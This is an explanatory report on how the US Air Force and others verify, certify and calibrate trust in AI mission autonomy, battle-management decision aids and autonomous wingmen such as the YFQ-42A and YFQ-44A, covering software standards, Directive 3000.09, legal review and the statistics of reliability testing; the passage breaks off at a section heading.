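# Verifying and trusting AI battle management and autonomous wingmen in crewed combat aircraft

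## The aircraft, the software and what has to be shown

Several air forces are preparing to fly piloted fighters with uncrewed jets that carry sensors and weapons and act under the pilot's direction, which is called manned-unmanned teaming. The best documented programme is the American Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Its first two types are the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril. (The Y marks a prototype; the production aircraft are the FQ-42 and FQ-44.) Air forces are also trying out software for battle management, which means deciding during an air battle which aircraft, sensors and weapons should deal with which targets, and in what order. The software is a decision aid that recommends an action to a person, who decides whether to take it.

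Both the jets and the decision aids can contain learned functions, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulated experience rather than from handwritten rules. These systems are hard to test and approve, in large part because engineers can't check a trained neural network against its requirements by reading it, as they can with a written rule.

### One mission from take-off to debrief

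The mission that follows is invented, but American crews have flown most of its parts separately.

An F-22 pilot is guarding a block of airspace with two FQ-44s as wingmen. Nobody flies the wingmen from the ground with a stick and throttle. Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft From Concept to Combat Readiness* reports that Anduril engineer Tyler Gavin told a 2026 panel the company had deliberately skipped that arrangement. The two jets take off and follow a planned route under flight autonomy, the software that keeps an uncrewed aircraft flying safely and includes its autopilot. At the edge of the operating area, mission autonomy takes control. This separate software chooses tactics and manoeuvres, and flight autonomy turns its commands, such as "go there at this speed", into movements of the throttle and control surfaces.

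Gavin described a real handover of this sort that took place in February 2026. Flight autonomy flew a YFQ-44A to its test airspace, where Hivemind, Shield AI's mission autonomy software, took control and flew a series of test cards (short written lists of tasks). Anduril's own mission autonomy then took over and flew the same cards on the same sortie. In The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026), Shield AI says Hivemind "assumes the role of a human pilot or operator"; one of its tasks is to reroute the aircraft around no-fly zones.

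The F-22 pilot controls the drone from a tablet. The US Air Force asked for kits of tablets and cables for this purpose in its budget request for 2026, according to TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First Fighters To Control Fighter Drone*. In a trial with an MQ-20, an older uncrewed jet that stands in for a CCA, an F-22 pilot ordered tactical manoeuvres, moved waypoints, set up a combat air patrol and assigned an airborne threat to engage, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*. Air Force officers call these short commands intent-based, meaning that the pilot gives the aim and the software works out the headings, speeds and spacing.

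Some way into the patrol, one wingman's sensors pick up four aircraft. Perception software sorts the raw returns into tracks and labels them, say as two fighters and two decoys. The tracks go by data link to the F-22 and to a battle manager, who sits in a control centre on the ground or in a radar aircraft well behind the fight and is also managing other fighters and a tanker. A decision aid combines the tracks with the fuel and weapons of every friendly aircraft and proposes three courses of action. Each is a sequence of steps, with named aircraft, weapons and timings, that meets the commander's aim. The top one sends both wingmen against the nearer pair while the F-22 stays back. The battle manager picks it and passes it to the pilot.

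The pilot agrees and taps "engage". Mission autonomy works out the approach, and when a wingman reaches a firing position it sends the pilot a request to shoot. The pilot confirms that the target is hostile and authorises the shot. Aerospace America reports that a test team at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida already requires this step for its experimental software, even for simulated shots. One of the officers on the panel attributed the requirement to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which he understood to keep humans in control of lethal decisions. The directive's wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is less strict.

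Flight autonomy then flies the wingmen home, and the pilot and battle manager review the recordings to find out why each aircraft acted as it did.

### Where the learned software sits

Learned software is least likely to be found in flight autonomy, because engineers have long experience of certifying ordinary autopilots. It has, however, flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 (see "From simulator to flight test"). Mission autonomy uses a wider mix of methods. Maj. Trent McMullen, who leads the Eglin work, said his team had flown one-against-one intercepts with software ranging from scripted rules of thumb to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. An "autonomous wingman" may therefore run on scripted rules, a trained network or a blend of the two, and the Air Force doesn't specify which in its contract announcements.

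Learned software is well suited to perception because nobody has managed to describe by hand what every aircraft looks like to every sensor. If the network mislabels a fighter as a decoy, the decision aid and the mission autonomy can both work as designed and still produce a bad result. The pilot's authorisation is only a partial safeguard, because the pilot sees the same labels. The remaining use for learned software is in decision aids, and the Air Force has tested several against human staff in a series of experiments called DASH (see "Testing AI advice on battle management").

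The division between flight autonomy and mission autonomy is also commercial, because the Air Force buys the mission software separately from the aircraft and wants to update it quickly. A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, defines how the two kinds of autonomy connect, so that any vendor's mission software can run on any compliant aircraft. By early 2026, RTX Collins was testing its software on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI was testing its own on the YFQ-44, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*.

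That arrangement makes it easier to replace a poor product, but harder to build up evidence about how the software performs. Flight autonomy stays with the airframe, so earlier test results still apply to it. Mission autonomy may change from one month to the next, and a commander can infer rather little about a rival's software, or the same vendor's next version, from one vendor's good record on a YFQ-44A. This is a strong case for putting any function that must never fail in the flight autonomy, which changes less often.

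### Passing the test and failing the task

Weighing this evidence requires defining four terms. Verification means showing that a system meets its written requirements. Validation means showing that the requirements, and the system built to them, fit the real task. The operating envelope is the stated set of conditions in which a system has been shown to work. Trust here is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong.

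A system can pass the first of these and fail the other three. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the written requirement for the "engage" command is that the wingman shall reach a firing position within 120 seconds, while staying at least 1,000 feet from any friendly aircraft, in at least 99 per cent of test runs. The contractor simulates 10,000 engagements and the software succeeds in 9,950 of them. That is 99.5 per cent, so the software has legitimately passed verification.

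Then a squadron tries the wingman and finds that it gets into position so fast because it switches on its radar and flies straight at the target, which reveals the whole formation. A pilot who taps "engage" in that situation wants a shot without alerting the enemy, but nobody wrote that into the requirement. The software fully meets a requirement that was wrong, which is a failure of validation. Another 10,000 runs of the same simulation would not have exposed it.

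Suppose also that every run had working GPS, a clean data link and no more than two targets. Those conditions are the operating envelope. The mission above had four contacts, so it falls outside the envelope. The software might cope with four, but the 99.5 per cent success rate is not evidence either way.

One pilot has seen twenty quick successes against pairs of targets and sends the same command against four. Another saw a single odd turn and has stopped using the command even where it works well. Both have badly calibrated trust, but counting how often they use the system won't reveal it. A battle manager's acceptance rate has the same limitation. If a decision aid gives good advice in 80 cases out of 100 and the battle manager accepts 80 recommendations, those may be exactly the 80 good ones. But if acceptance has no connection with quality, the battle manager will on average accept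 64 good recommendations and 16 bad ones, and reject 16 good ones.

Official statements use these terms more loosely. The U.S. Air Force announcement on the shared architecture has "validates" in its headline, and Gavin's account of the February sortie used the same word. The sortie showed that two vendors' software could run through one interface on one aircraft. That result is closer to verification than to validation, and it doesn't show whether either vendor's tactics were any good.

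### Three claims that need different evidence

Talk of showing that an autonomous wingman "works" tends to run three claims together.

The safety claim is that the aircraft will not crash or hit its leader. Engineers can write limits for this as numbers because it concerns quantities they can measure, such as height, airspeed and the distance to the next aircraft. They can also add runtime assurance, a simpler, trusted monitor that checks a complex controller in flight and overrides it before it breaks a safety limit. The monitor can do this without evaluating tactics. Existing engineering methods suit this claim better than the other two, but no one has settled it, and a YFQ-42A has already crashed in testing.

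The intent claim is that the aircraft will do what the pilot meant. Simulation alone cannot establish this, because a simulated pilot's intent is whatever the programmer wrote. The evidence has to come from real pilots who give commands under a realistic workload and then compare what they wanted with what they got. Testers at Eglin have begun this work. In their most recent trial, an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two XQ-58s, uncrewed jets of roughly CCA size, in a two-against-two fight beyond visual range, where crews rely on sensors instead of their eyes. The trial mainly studied the workload and awareness of a pilot managing several aircraft at once. It led to recommendations about how the cockpit should display what the autonomy is doing and is about to do, which suggests that the display may be at fault as easily as the algorithm when a wingman does the wrong thing.

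The quality claim is that the tactical choice, or the advice to the battle manager, is good. It is hard to say what to compare it with. Testers can use an expert's choice or the outcomes of many simulated battles, but the simulations depend on a model of the enemy, and air forces keep their best models secret and may have got them wrong. There is less public evidence on this claim than on the others.

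Evidence for one of these three claims does not establish the others. A wingman may keep a safe distance and obey every command but still choose poor firing positions, or it may have excellent tactics but ignore the pilot. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target, with a human overseeing the release. Edwards Air Force Base's *Air Dominance Combined Test Force* presents this as evidence of "program maturity and operational validation". The firing is good evidence that the aircraft can release a missile on a person's authority, but a single shot at a digital target can hardly settle whether the software can tell a shot worth taking from a wasted one.

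### Where the programmes stand in late 2026

The aircraft have moved into production before most of this evidence is available. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force announced production contracts for both types, totalling at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The service eventually wants about 1,000. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes a six-year pool of six mission software vendors. Three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI) begin a contest in two six-month phases that should produce a primary supplier by summer 2027. The government has therefore ordered the airframes about a year before it expects to choose their main mission software. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if operators find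 that the software meets their needs, so full payment depends on validation as well as verification. A second batch of designs, Increment 2, is still in its concept phase, which could end by May 2027, and up to six designs could go forward, according to Novelly (2026) in *Up to six designs could move ahead*.

Crewed fighters joined the flights late in the sequence, flying alongside both types during the summer of 2026 without controlling them. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reported that in early October an F-22 pilot issued what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, whose software carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. This is the closest public match to the example mission, although it used one wingman instead of two, and it bears mostly on the intent claim. In November, *First-ever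 Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Hivemind had for the first time flown CCAs in a formation of several aircraft and carried out counter-air tactics beyond visual range. This adds little support for the quality claim, because carrying out a tactic does not show that the software can choose the right one.

In July, front-line crews also flew the aircraft. The Experimental Operations Unit, the squadron-sized group preparing the CCA for service, flew repeated sorties from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to practise Agile Combat Employment, the Air Force's plan for working from scattered, sparsely equipped bases. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026) quotes the unit's commander describing the purpose as "getting the systems into the hands of the warfighter".

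The first large exercise is only now under way. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida to join Exercise Emerald Flag, according to *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 3 December 2026). The Air Force had reported no result by then. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, had said in September that the exercise would be small and would be the first live run of the whole CCA chain, as part of an attack with older and newer crewed fighters. He hoped it would build trust in the aircraft, and he gave equal weight to basic questions such as "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?"

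Outside the United States, Australia has the most visible programme, built around Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a CCA-type aircraft. According to Boeing's account in *Collaborative combat aircraft flown in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026 by Boeing* (Military Embedded Systems, 2026), it flew with F-35s, an F-15EX and several radar and support aircraft in that exercise in June 2026. The American pair reached a large exercise six months later. In Europe, Airbus and the American firm Kratos have completed the first European flight of the U740 Valkyrie, a relative of Eglin's XQ-58s. In 2025 Britain announced StormShroud, a small drone that jams enemy radar to support Typhoon and F-35 crews. Turkey's Kızılelma, an uncrewed jet fighter, shot down a jet-powered target with an air-to-air missile in November 2025, according to its maker, Baykar. China paraded several types of uncrewed combat jet in Beijing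 in September 2025. There is little public evidence of how well the software in any of these aircraft performs, and almost none for China's.

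## The approvals an AI function needs before it is fielded

Airworthiness engineers, software specialists, lawyers and testers each review a different aspect of the AI in an American combat aircraft, and no single official approves all of it. Some weapons also need the agreement of three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. Suppose a vendor trains a small neural network to choose how an FQ-44 approaches a target after the pilot taps "engage". The network would need the following approvals before it reached a squadron.

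| Approval | Who decides in the US Air Force | Main evidence | What a software change reopens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness | The technical airworthiness authority | Compliance with the criteria agreed for that aircraft | Every criterion the change affects |
| Software assurance | Programme engineers and safety officials, who report to the airworthiness authority | Links from requirements to code, reviews, test coverage | Every requirement and test linked to the changed code |
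| Weapons policy | Three senior Pentagon officials, if the weapon is autonomous | Human control, test plans and then test results | The whole review, if the change is substantial |
| Legal review | Air Force lawyers, with the Pentagon's general counsel for weapons in senior review | Intended use and expected effects | A review of the modification |
| Operational testing | The service's test agency, with the Pentagon's test office over larger programmes | Performance with ordinary crews in realistic conditions | Tests of safety features and of any new operating state |

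Much of this work overlaps in time. A decision aid on a battle manager's console in a ground control centre doesn't need airworthiness approval because it doesn't fly, and it probably doesn't need the senior weapons review either.

### Tracing code to requirements

American military engineers take their airworthiness criteria from MIL-HDBK-516C (2014), a guidance handbook that covers areas including structures, engines, flight controls and software. They pick the criteria that apply to a particular aircraft and agree with the maker how to show compliance with each. That list becomes the aircraft's certification basis. The technical airworthiness authority, a senior engineer outside the programme office, then judges the evidence and clears the aircraft to fly. An aircraft that fails a criterion can still fly if a sufficiently senior official accepts the remaining risk in writing.

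The best-known method for approving software is DO-178C, a civil aviation standard published in 2011 by RTCA, an American standards body. Military programmes often borrow it. Engineers first assign the software a level according to what would happen if it failed, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The standard sets 26 objectives for level D and 71 for level A.

One thing reviewers check is traceability. Engineers break each broad requirement into detailed ones, then write code and tests for each detailed requirement. A reviewer can follow the links in both directions. If code traces back to no requirement, it adds behaviour that nobody asked for, and the developer has to remove or justify it.

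The other is structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a handwritten rule might request a shot if the track is hostile, the target is in range, and friendly aircraft are clear. The three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough: one with all three true, and three that each make one condition false. If the programmer forgot the check on friendly aircraft, the test in which they are not clear will wrongly produce a shot request.

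### Full coverage of an empty box

Now put the approach network through the same process. Say it takes in 20 numbers (ranges, speeds, angles), passes them through two layers of 256 units and puts out four commands. Each hidden layer computes

y = max(0, Wx + b)

where x is the input, W is a table of trained weights and b a list of trained offsets. Counting the weights and offsets in all the layers gives 5,376 + 65,792 + 1,028 = 72,196 trained numbers. The program that does the arithmetic may be only fifty lines long.

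Those fifty lines pass easily. They trace to a requirement to multiply the input by a stored table, and a handful of inputs will achieve full coverage by running every statement and exercising both sides of max(0, ·). But if an engineer replaced all 72,196 trained weights with random numbers, the coverage score would barely change, even though the aircraft would no longer fly sensibly. Coverage was a good proxy for thorough testing when the behaviour was in the code, but here it is in the weights, and no reviewer can name the requirement that an individual weight fulfils.

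Changes to an AI function are harder to approve than changes to ordinary flight software. When a programmer edits ordinary software, the team uses an impact analysis to identify the affected requirements and repeats only those tests. Retraining typically changes nearly every weight, so the team can't safely rely on any of the earlier test results.

An engineer can check an entry in an ordinary data file, such as fuel flow at a given altitude, against a known correct value. A single network weight has no such value, so DO-178C's existing rules for data files only partly address a weight table, even though it is a data file. Engineers can still test the whole network from outside, within statistical limits (see "Why learned decision software is hard to verify"). Programmes can also put a conventional monitor around the network, so that the airworthiness case rests on the monitor (see "Software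 that limits what a learned pilot can do"). This may well get the aircraft cleared to fly, but it does not improve the network's tactics.

None of this applies to ordinary code written by an AI. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. A reviewer can read and trace such code, however fast a model produces it.

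The American military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, bases the scrutiny software gets on how bad a mishap could be and how much control the software has over it. Software that can cause a catastrophe with no time for anyone to step in gets the highest criticality index, and engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code. Software that only informs a person's decision gets an index two steps lower for the same catastrophe, and the analysis can stop at requirements and architecture. A battle-management aid would usually be in this second group. The lower index assumes that the person will catch the software's mistakes, which is doubtful when the person is looking at the same mislabelled tracks.

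### Standards written for learned software

The most direct attempt to fill the gap is ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe). A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, began work on it in 2019, and it was still a draft at the end of 2025. Under the draft, developers trace requirements to the data instead of to each weight. They specify which conditions the training set must cover and in what proportions, and show how they kept the test data separate from the training data. They then verify the trained model against its requirements, freeze it, and hand it over as a specification that software engineers implement under DO-178C in the usual way.

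The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken a similar approach. Its second concept paper, published in March 2024, adds a loop for managing data and checking the training to the usual V-shaped development process, turning it into a W. EASA also sorts applications by the human's role. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 teams a person with the machine, and level 3 is advanced automation. A decision aid for battle management would be level 1, and a wingman level 2 or 3. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with comments due by February 2026.

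ARP6983 and EASA's concept paper are of limited use for an autonomous wingman. EASA does not certify combat aircraft, so an air force would have to adopt the rules by choice. A more serious problem is the kinds of learning they cover. The first issue of ARP6983 covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples and then stays fixed. EASA's concept paper adds unsupervised learning but defers reinforcement learning. This scope suits a perception network that distinguishes fighters from decoys, but not a tactics network that learned by trial and error in a simulator, because the tactics network has no labelled data set whose coverage anyone could check. The nearest equivalent is the simulator together with the scoring rule, and it's not obvious what it would mean for either to be "representative".

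Britain's Ministry of Defence approaches the problem through management. Its policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, dates from November 2024 and is binding within defence. It requires each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams to assess ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life. The policy leaves the engineering proof to other rules, chiefly the military airworthiness regulations and the British practice of the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case can include evidence about a neural network more readily than a coverage table can, but it depends more on the reader's judgement.

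Australian units have less guidance. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, compares coalition partners' policies on AI targeting and offers five draft procedures for units. It invites further work on guidance that the formal doctrine cycle has yet to release. Chinese and Turkish authorities have published nothing comparable on how they approve learned software in combat aircraft.

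### When a wingman counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The category does not depend on how much AI is on board. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and prioritise targets, and time the shot, as long as a person decides which targets to attack.

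The invented mission is semi-autonomous because the pilot authorised a shot at a particular aircraft. It would still be semi-autonomous if the pilot had authorised an attack on the pair, because a particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group. A type of aircraft does not, so an order to attack any fighter of a given model within a set area of airspace would make the wingman an autonomous weapon. The same jet with the same software could carry out either kind of order, and a single autonomous mode is enough to require senior review, unless that mode is exempt.

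That review happens twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times, joined by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering at the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment at the second. At the first review, the officials check the design and the test plans. At the second, they need results from tests under realistic conditions that include enemy action, as well as demonstrations that operators can exercise judgement over the use of force and that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct bad behaviour.

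Several kinds of weapon escape the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised systems that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and engage only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people)
- supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets
- systems that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel

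The directive's exemptions for defence appear to cover a CCA that automatically shoots down missiles heading for its F-22 or for itself, as long as the pilot can stop it. It is less clear whether they would also cover shooting at the fighter that launched the missiles, because the directive leaves the meaning of "materiel" to a separate dictionary and doesn't address an aircraft with a pilot inside. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed wingmen.

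"Fielding" means operational use, not tests, exercises or experiments, so Emerald Flag does not trigger the later review, however realistic it is. If there is an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

Outsiders can't tell whether any CCA has been through this process. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The production contracts don't show whether one has, since a CCA that always waits for a pilot's permission to attack would need no senior review.

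The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover software that recommends a course of action to a battle manager. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this a mistake. It argues that the lethal decision is moving from the drone to the software that fuses sensor data and assigns targets, so the directive's definition should cover any software capable of selecting and engaging targets without further human intervention. The argument is good for software that issues orders to aircraft, but weaker for a tool that only advises. The proposed definition would also exclude such a tool because a person still chooses, even though a tired battle manager who accepts every recommendation has handed over most of the choice.

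### A revision past its deadline

The latest version of Directive 3000.09 known to be public is dated 25 January 2023. It made only small changes to the 2012 original, which it replaced. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, welcomed it as a clarification. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the changes were not radical and called the result an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

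A larger change may be coming. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. No new text had appeared by late September, according to 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Xinhua report relaying the Washington Post.

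Senator Ruben Gallego objected within a week. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update could shorten testing and lead to friendly fire, and that an enemy might provoke such an accident so that the United States would lose its bases in an allied country. He asked about recommendations from decision aids as well as about weapons. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he trusted the military to put reliability first, though he thought Congress could usefully write human judgement into law. A Just Security analysis favours tighter definitions over an overhaul, on the ground that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons.

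The directive calls for appropriate human judgement, which is looser than requiring a human operator in the loop, and it sets out a process for approving weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

Congress may write part of the policy into law. A Senate committee has approved provisions on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS reports that the Senate's defence bill would make some of the directive's testing rules law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. The bill would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, a phrase it does not define.

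International commitments are weaker still. According to 谭, in the closing stage of UN talks in Geneva in September 2026, American and Russian diplomats pushed to delete clauses that would have required AI weapons to work predictably and reliably, and people to review targets identified by AI before a strike. The UN text was not legally binding anyway. Those clauses resemble parts of the 2023 directive, so the episode offers only a weak hint about where the revision is heading. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in talks that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks recorded such an agreement, so engineers have no text from which to derive a test.

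### What the lawyers need from the testers

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, requires member states to conduct a legal review of any new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. Britain, Australia and China are members. The United States and Turkey are not, but American policy has required such reviews since the 1970s. Directive 3000.09 also requires lawyers to review the purchase or modification of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review. Weapons in senior review need a preliminary legal opinion before development and a full one before fielding.

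For a conventional missile, the lawyers ask whether the weapon causes needless suffering, whether it is indiscriminate by nature, and whether a treaty bans it. The FQ-44's missile is familiar and raises no new difficulty, but it is uncertain which aircraft the missile will be sent towards, and a lawyer can judge that only from the testers' error rates. Suppose testers report that the perception network mistakes an airliner for a transport aircraft once in 5,000 sightings, in clear weather with no jamming. The lawyer can approve use in those conditions with a pilot confirming each target. That figure is little guide to the error rate in bad weather, and it may not apply at all after the vendor retrains the network. Governments rarely publish these reviews, so outsiders can't see how lawyers have handled the problem.

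### Retesting after a change

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is most specific about testing. Whichever purchasing route a programme takes, the directive requires realistic trials against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" and a search for unanticipated emergent behaviour. After initial operational testing, engineers must check that any further change has not degraded critical safety features and identify any new operating states. Each new or revised state gets its own tests. A change to the state transition matrix, which records how the system can move from one state to another, may require follow-on operational testing of the whole system.

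The rule fits software with handwritten modes. For example, a wingman might have three states (patrol, track and request a shot) and be allowed to move only from patrol to track and from track to request. If a programmer adds a direct path from patrol to request, the matrix changes and testers will notice. But if the vendor retrains the network that decides when to leave "track", the wingman could start requesting shots at twice the distance with the same states and permitted moves. On a narrow reading, the rule would then require only a check that the safety features still work. The wingman could pass that check without anyone testing whether the new shots are tactically sound.

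The trigger for a new senior review is looser. A weapon that has already passed needs one if its algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. The directive does not define "substantially". Several vendors will be updating mission autonomy on a short cycle, so somebody will have to decide dozens of times whether a retrained network is still covered by that approval. The White House's NSPM-11 calls for contracts or other means to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system on which troops depend without the government's knowledge and approval, but it does not specify how much retesting a change requires.

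The review also covers doctrine, because the officials who approve fielding must check that crews have suitable tactics and training. The US Air Force published a doctrine note on AI, AFDN 25-1, in April 2025. It gives commanders general guidance on using AI but does not replace tactics written for a particular wingman.

### A smaller test office

Several of the retesting duties apply only "as directed by the DOT&E", the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director heads a Pentagon office that Congress created in 1983 to assess new weapons independently of the services that buy them. Under Directive 3000.09 the director oversees test standards for autonomous weapons, evaluates whether the larger programmes have met them, approves those programmes' test plans and sets the rules for collecting data after fielding. In December 2024 the Pentagon gave the office more to oversee by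 issuing Manual 5000.101, its first manual devoted to operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

Less than six months later, in May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. The Pentagon put the saving at more than $300 million a year. Hegseth's argument has some merit. DOT&E mostly reviews tests that the services' own agencies run, and the order did not affect the Air Force's agency. A second layer of review also takes time, which is a problem for software that changes monthly.

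Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts reckless and warned that the office might be unable to oversee critical programmes. His side seems to have the stronger case on learned software. The services that want the aircraft run their own test agencies, and an outside check is most useful where standards are unsettled and a programme can choose its own measure of success. The office also lost about half its people, leaving 46, just as its work on AI was growing. NSPM-11 has since ordered standardised methods for testing AI in national security, due on 3 October 2026. Good methods could reduce the office's work, but someone still has to read the results for each new version of each vendor's software, and the 2023 directive assigns much of that work to the office.

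## Why learned decision software is hard to verify

The Pentagon's test office couldn't test a tactics network the way it tests a radar, even if it rehired everyone it lost. Nobody can fully specify what a good tactical decision is. There are far more situations than anyone could try, war will differ from the network's training, and the vendor may replace the software before the testers have finished. Extra staff would speed up retesting but do little about the other problems.

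### No full specification of a good decision

Testers need a requirement to test against, such as a minimum distance of 1,000 feet from other aircraft. Writing one is much harder for the hypothetical approach network, which plans how an FQ-44 closes on a target. A requirement to "take the approach most likely to destroy the target" would let the wingman use all its fuel and missiles on two fighters while bombers follow thirty miles behind. If the requirement added "without wasting missiles", testers would have to define waste, which depends on what the enemy does next.

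Engineers can instead write partial requirements, which are rules that any good decision must obey. For example, the wingman must never request a shot at a track labelled friendly or choose a path that leaves too little fuel to get home. Both rules are useful and testable, but a wingman that turns for home at the first contact obeys them. To rule that out, the engineers have to say what the wingman must do, such as "request a shot whenever a hostile aircraft is in range". But that rule is wrong when the right decision is to hold fire, as in the bomber example. No air force has published a list of requirements that solves this problem.

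Reinforcement learning uses a training score that looks like a specification. Suppose the score gives 1 point for a destroyed target and takes away 1 for a lost wingman and 0.1 for each missile fired. The network will learn to treat a wingman as worth ten missiles because its developers chose those figures. Testers can verify that the network scores well, but whether a wingman should be worth ten missiles is a question of validation that only a commander can answer.

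### What a run of successes can prove

The approach network takes in 20 numbers. If engineers tried only ten values of each, they would have 10²⁰ combinations to run, which would take about three million years at a million a second. A real engagement also involves a long series of such decisions, which adds to the number of cases. Testers can therefore run only a sample, but they can calculate the most that a sample with no failures would prove.

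Suppose that each of n independent trials has the same unknown probability p of failure. The probability that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they do all succeed, the 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would still have a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

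p ≈ 3/n

For 20 trials, the exact equation gives 13.9 per cent, so a wingman that completes 20 intercepts without a failure may still fail about one time in seven.

The same reasoning applies to flight hours. Showing that software causes no more than one aircraft loss in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a loss. One aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years. If the 150 aircraft that the US Air Force has ordered each flew 200 hours a year (an invented figure), the fleet would need ten years. A single loss during that time would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the total to about 474,000 hours.

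This problem is old and not limited to neural networks. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing of such software would take an exorbitant amount of time. Civil aviation usually aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and demonstrating that would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. Littlewood likewise judged in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest".

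Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, was more hopeful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warned that standards are therefore unlikely to require a number, so a team that only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. His position suits autonomous wingmen well. An air force might accept a mission failure rate of one in 1,000, which 3,000 trials without a failure would support. It would want a far lower rate for collisions with the F-22, which trials alone can't demonstrate.

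All of this assumes independent trials, which testers rarely have. Suppose 1,000 simulated intercepts consist of 50 scenarios, each run 20 times with small variations. If every repeat of a scenario ends the same way, the testers have only 50 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 0.3 per cent to 5.8 per cent. Live trials tend to share a test range, a few crews and one type of target drone. Simulated trials share a simulator, so an error in its missile model affects every run.

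Checking one vendor's software against a second vendor's has limited value because both may make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli found it problematic to assume that separately written programs fail independently. Two networks trained in the same simulator probably share even more mistakes.

### When war differs from training

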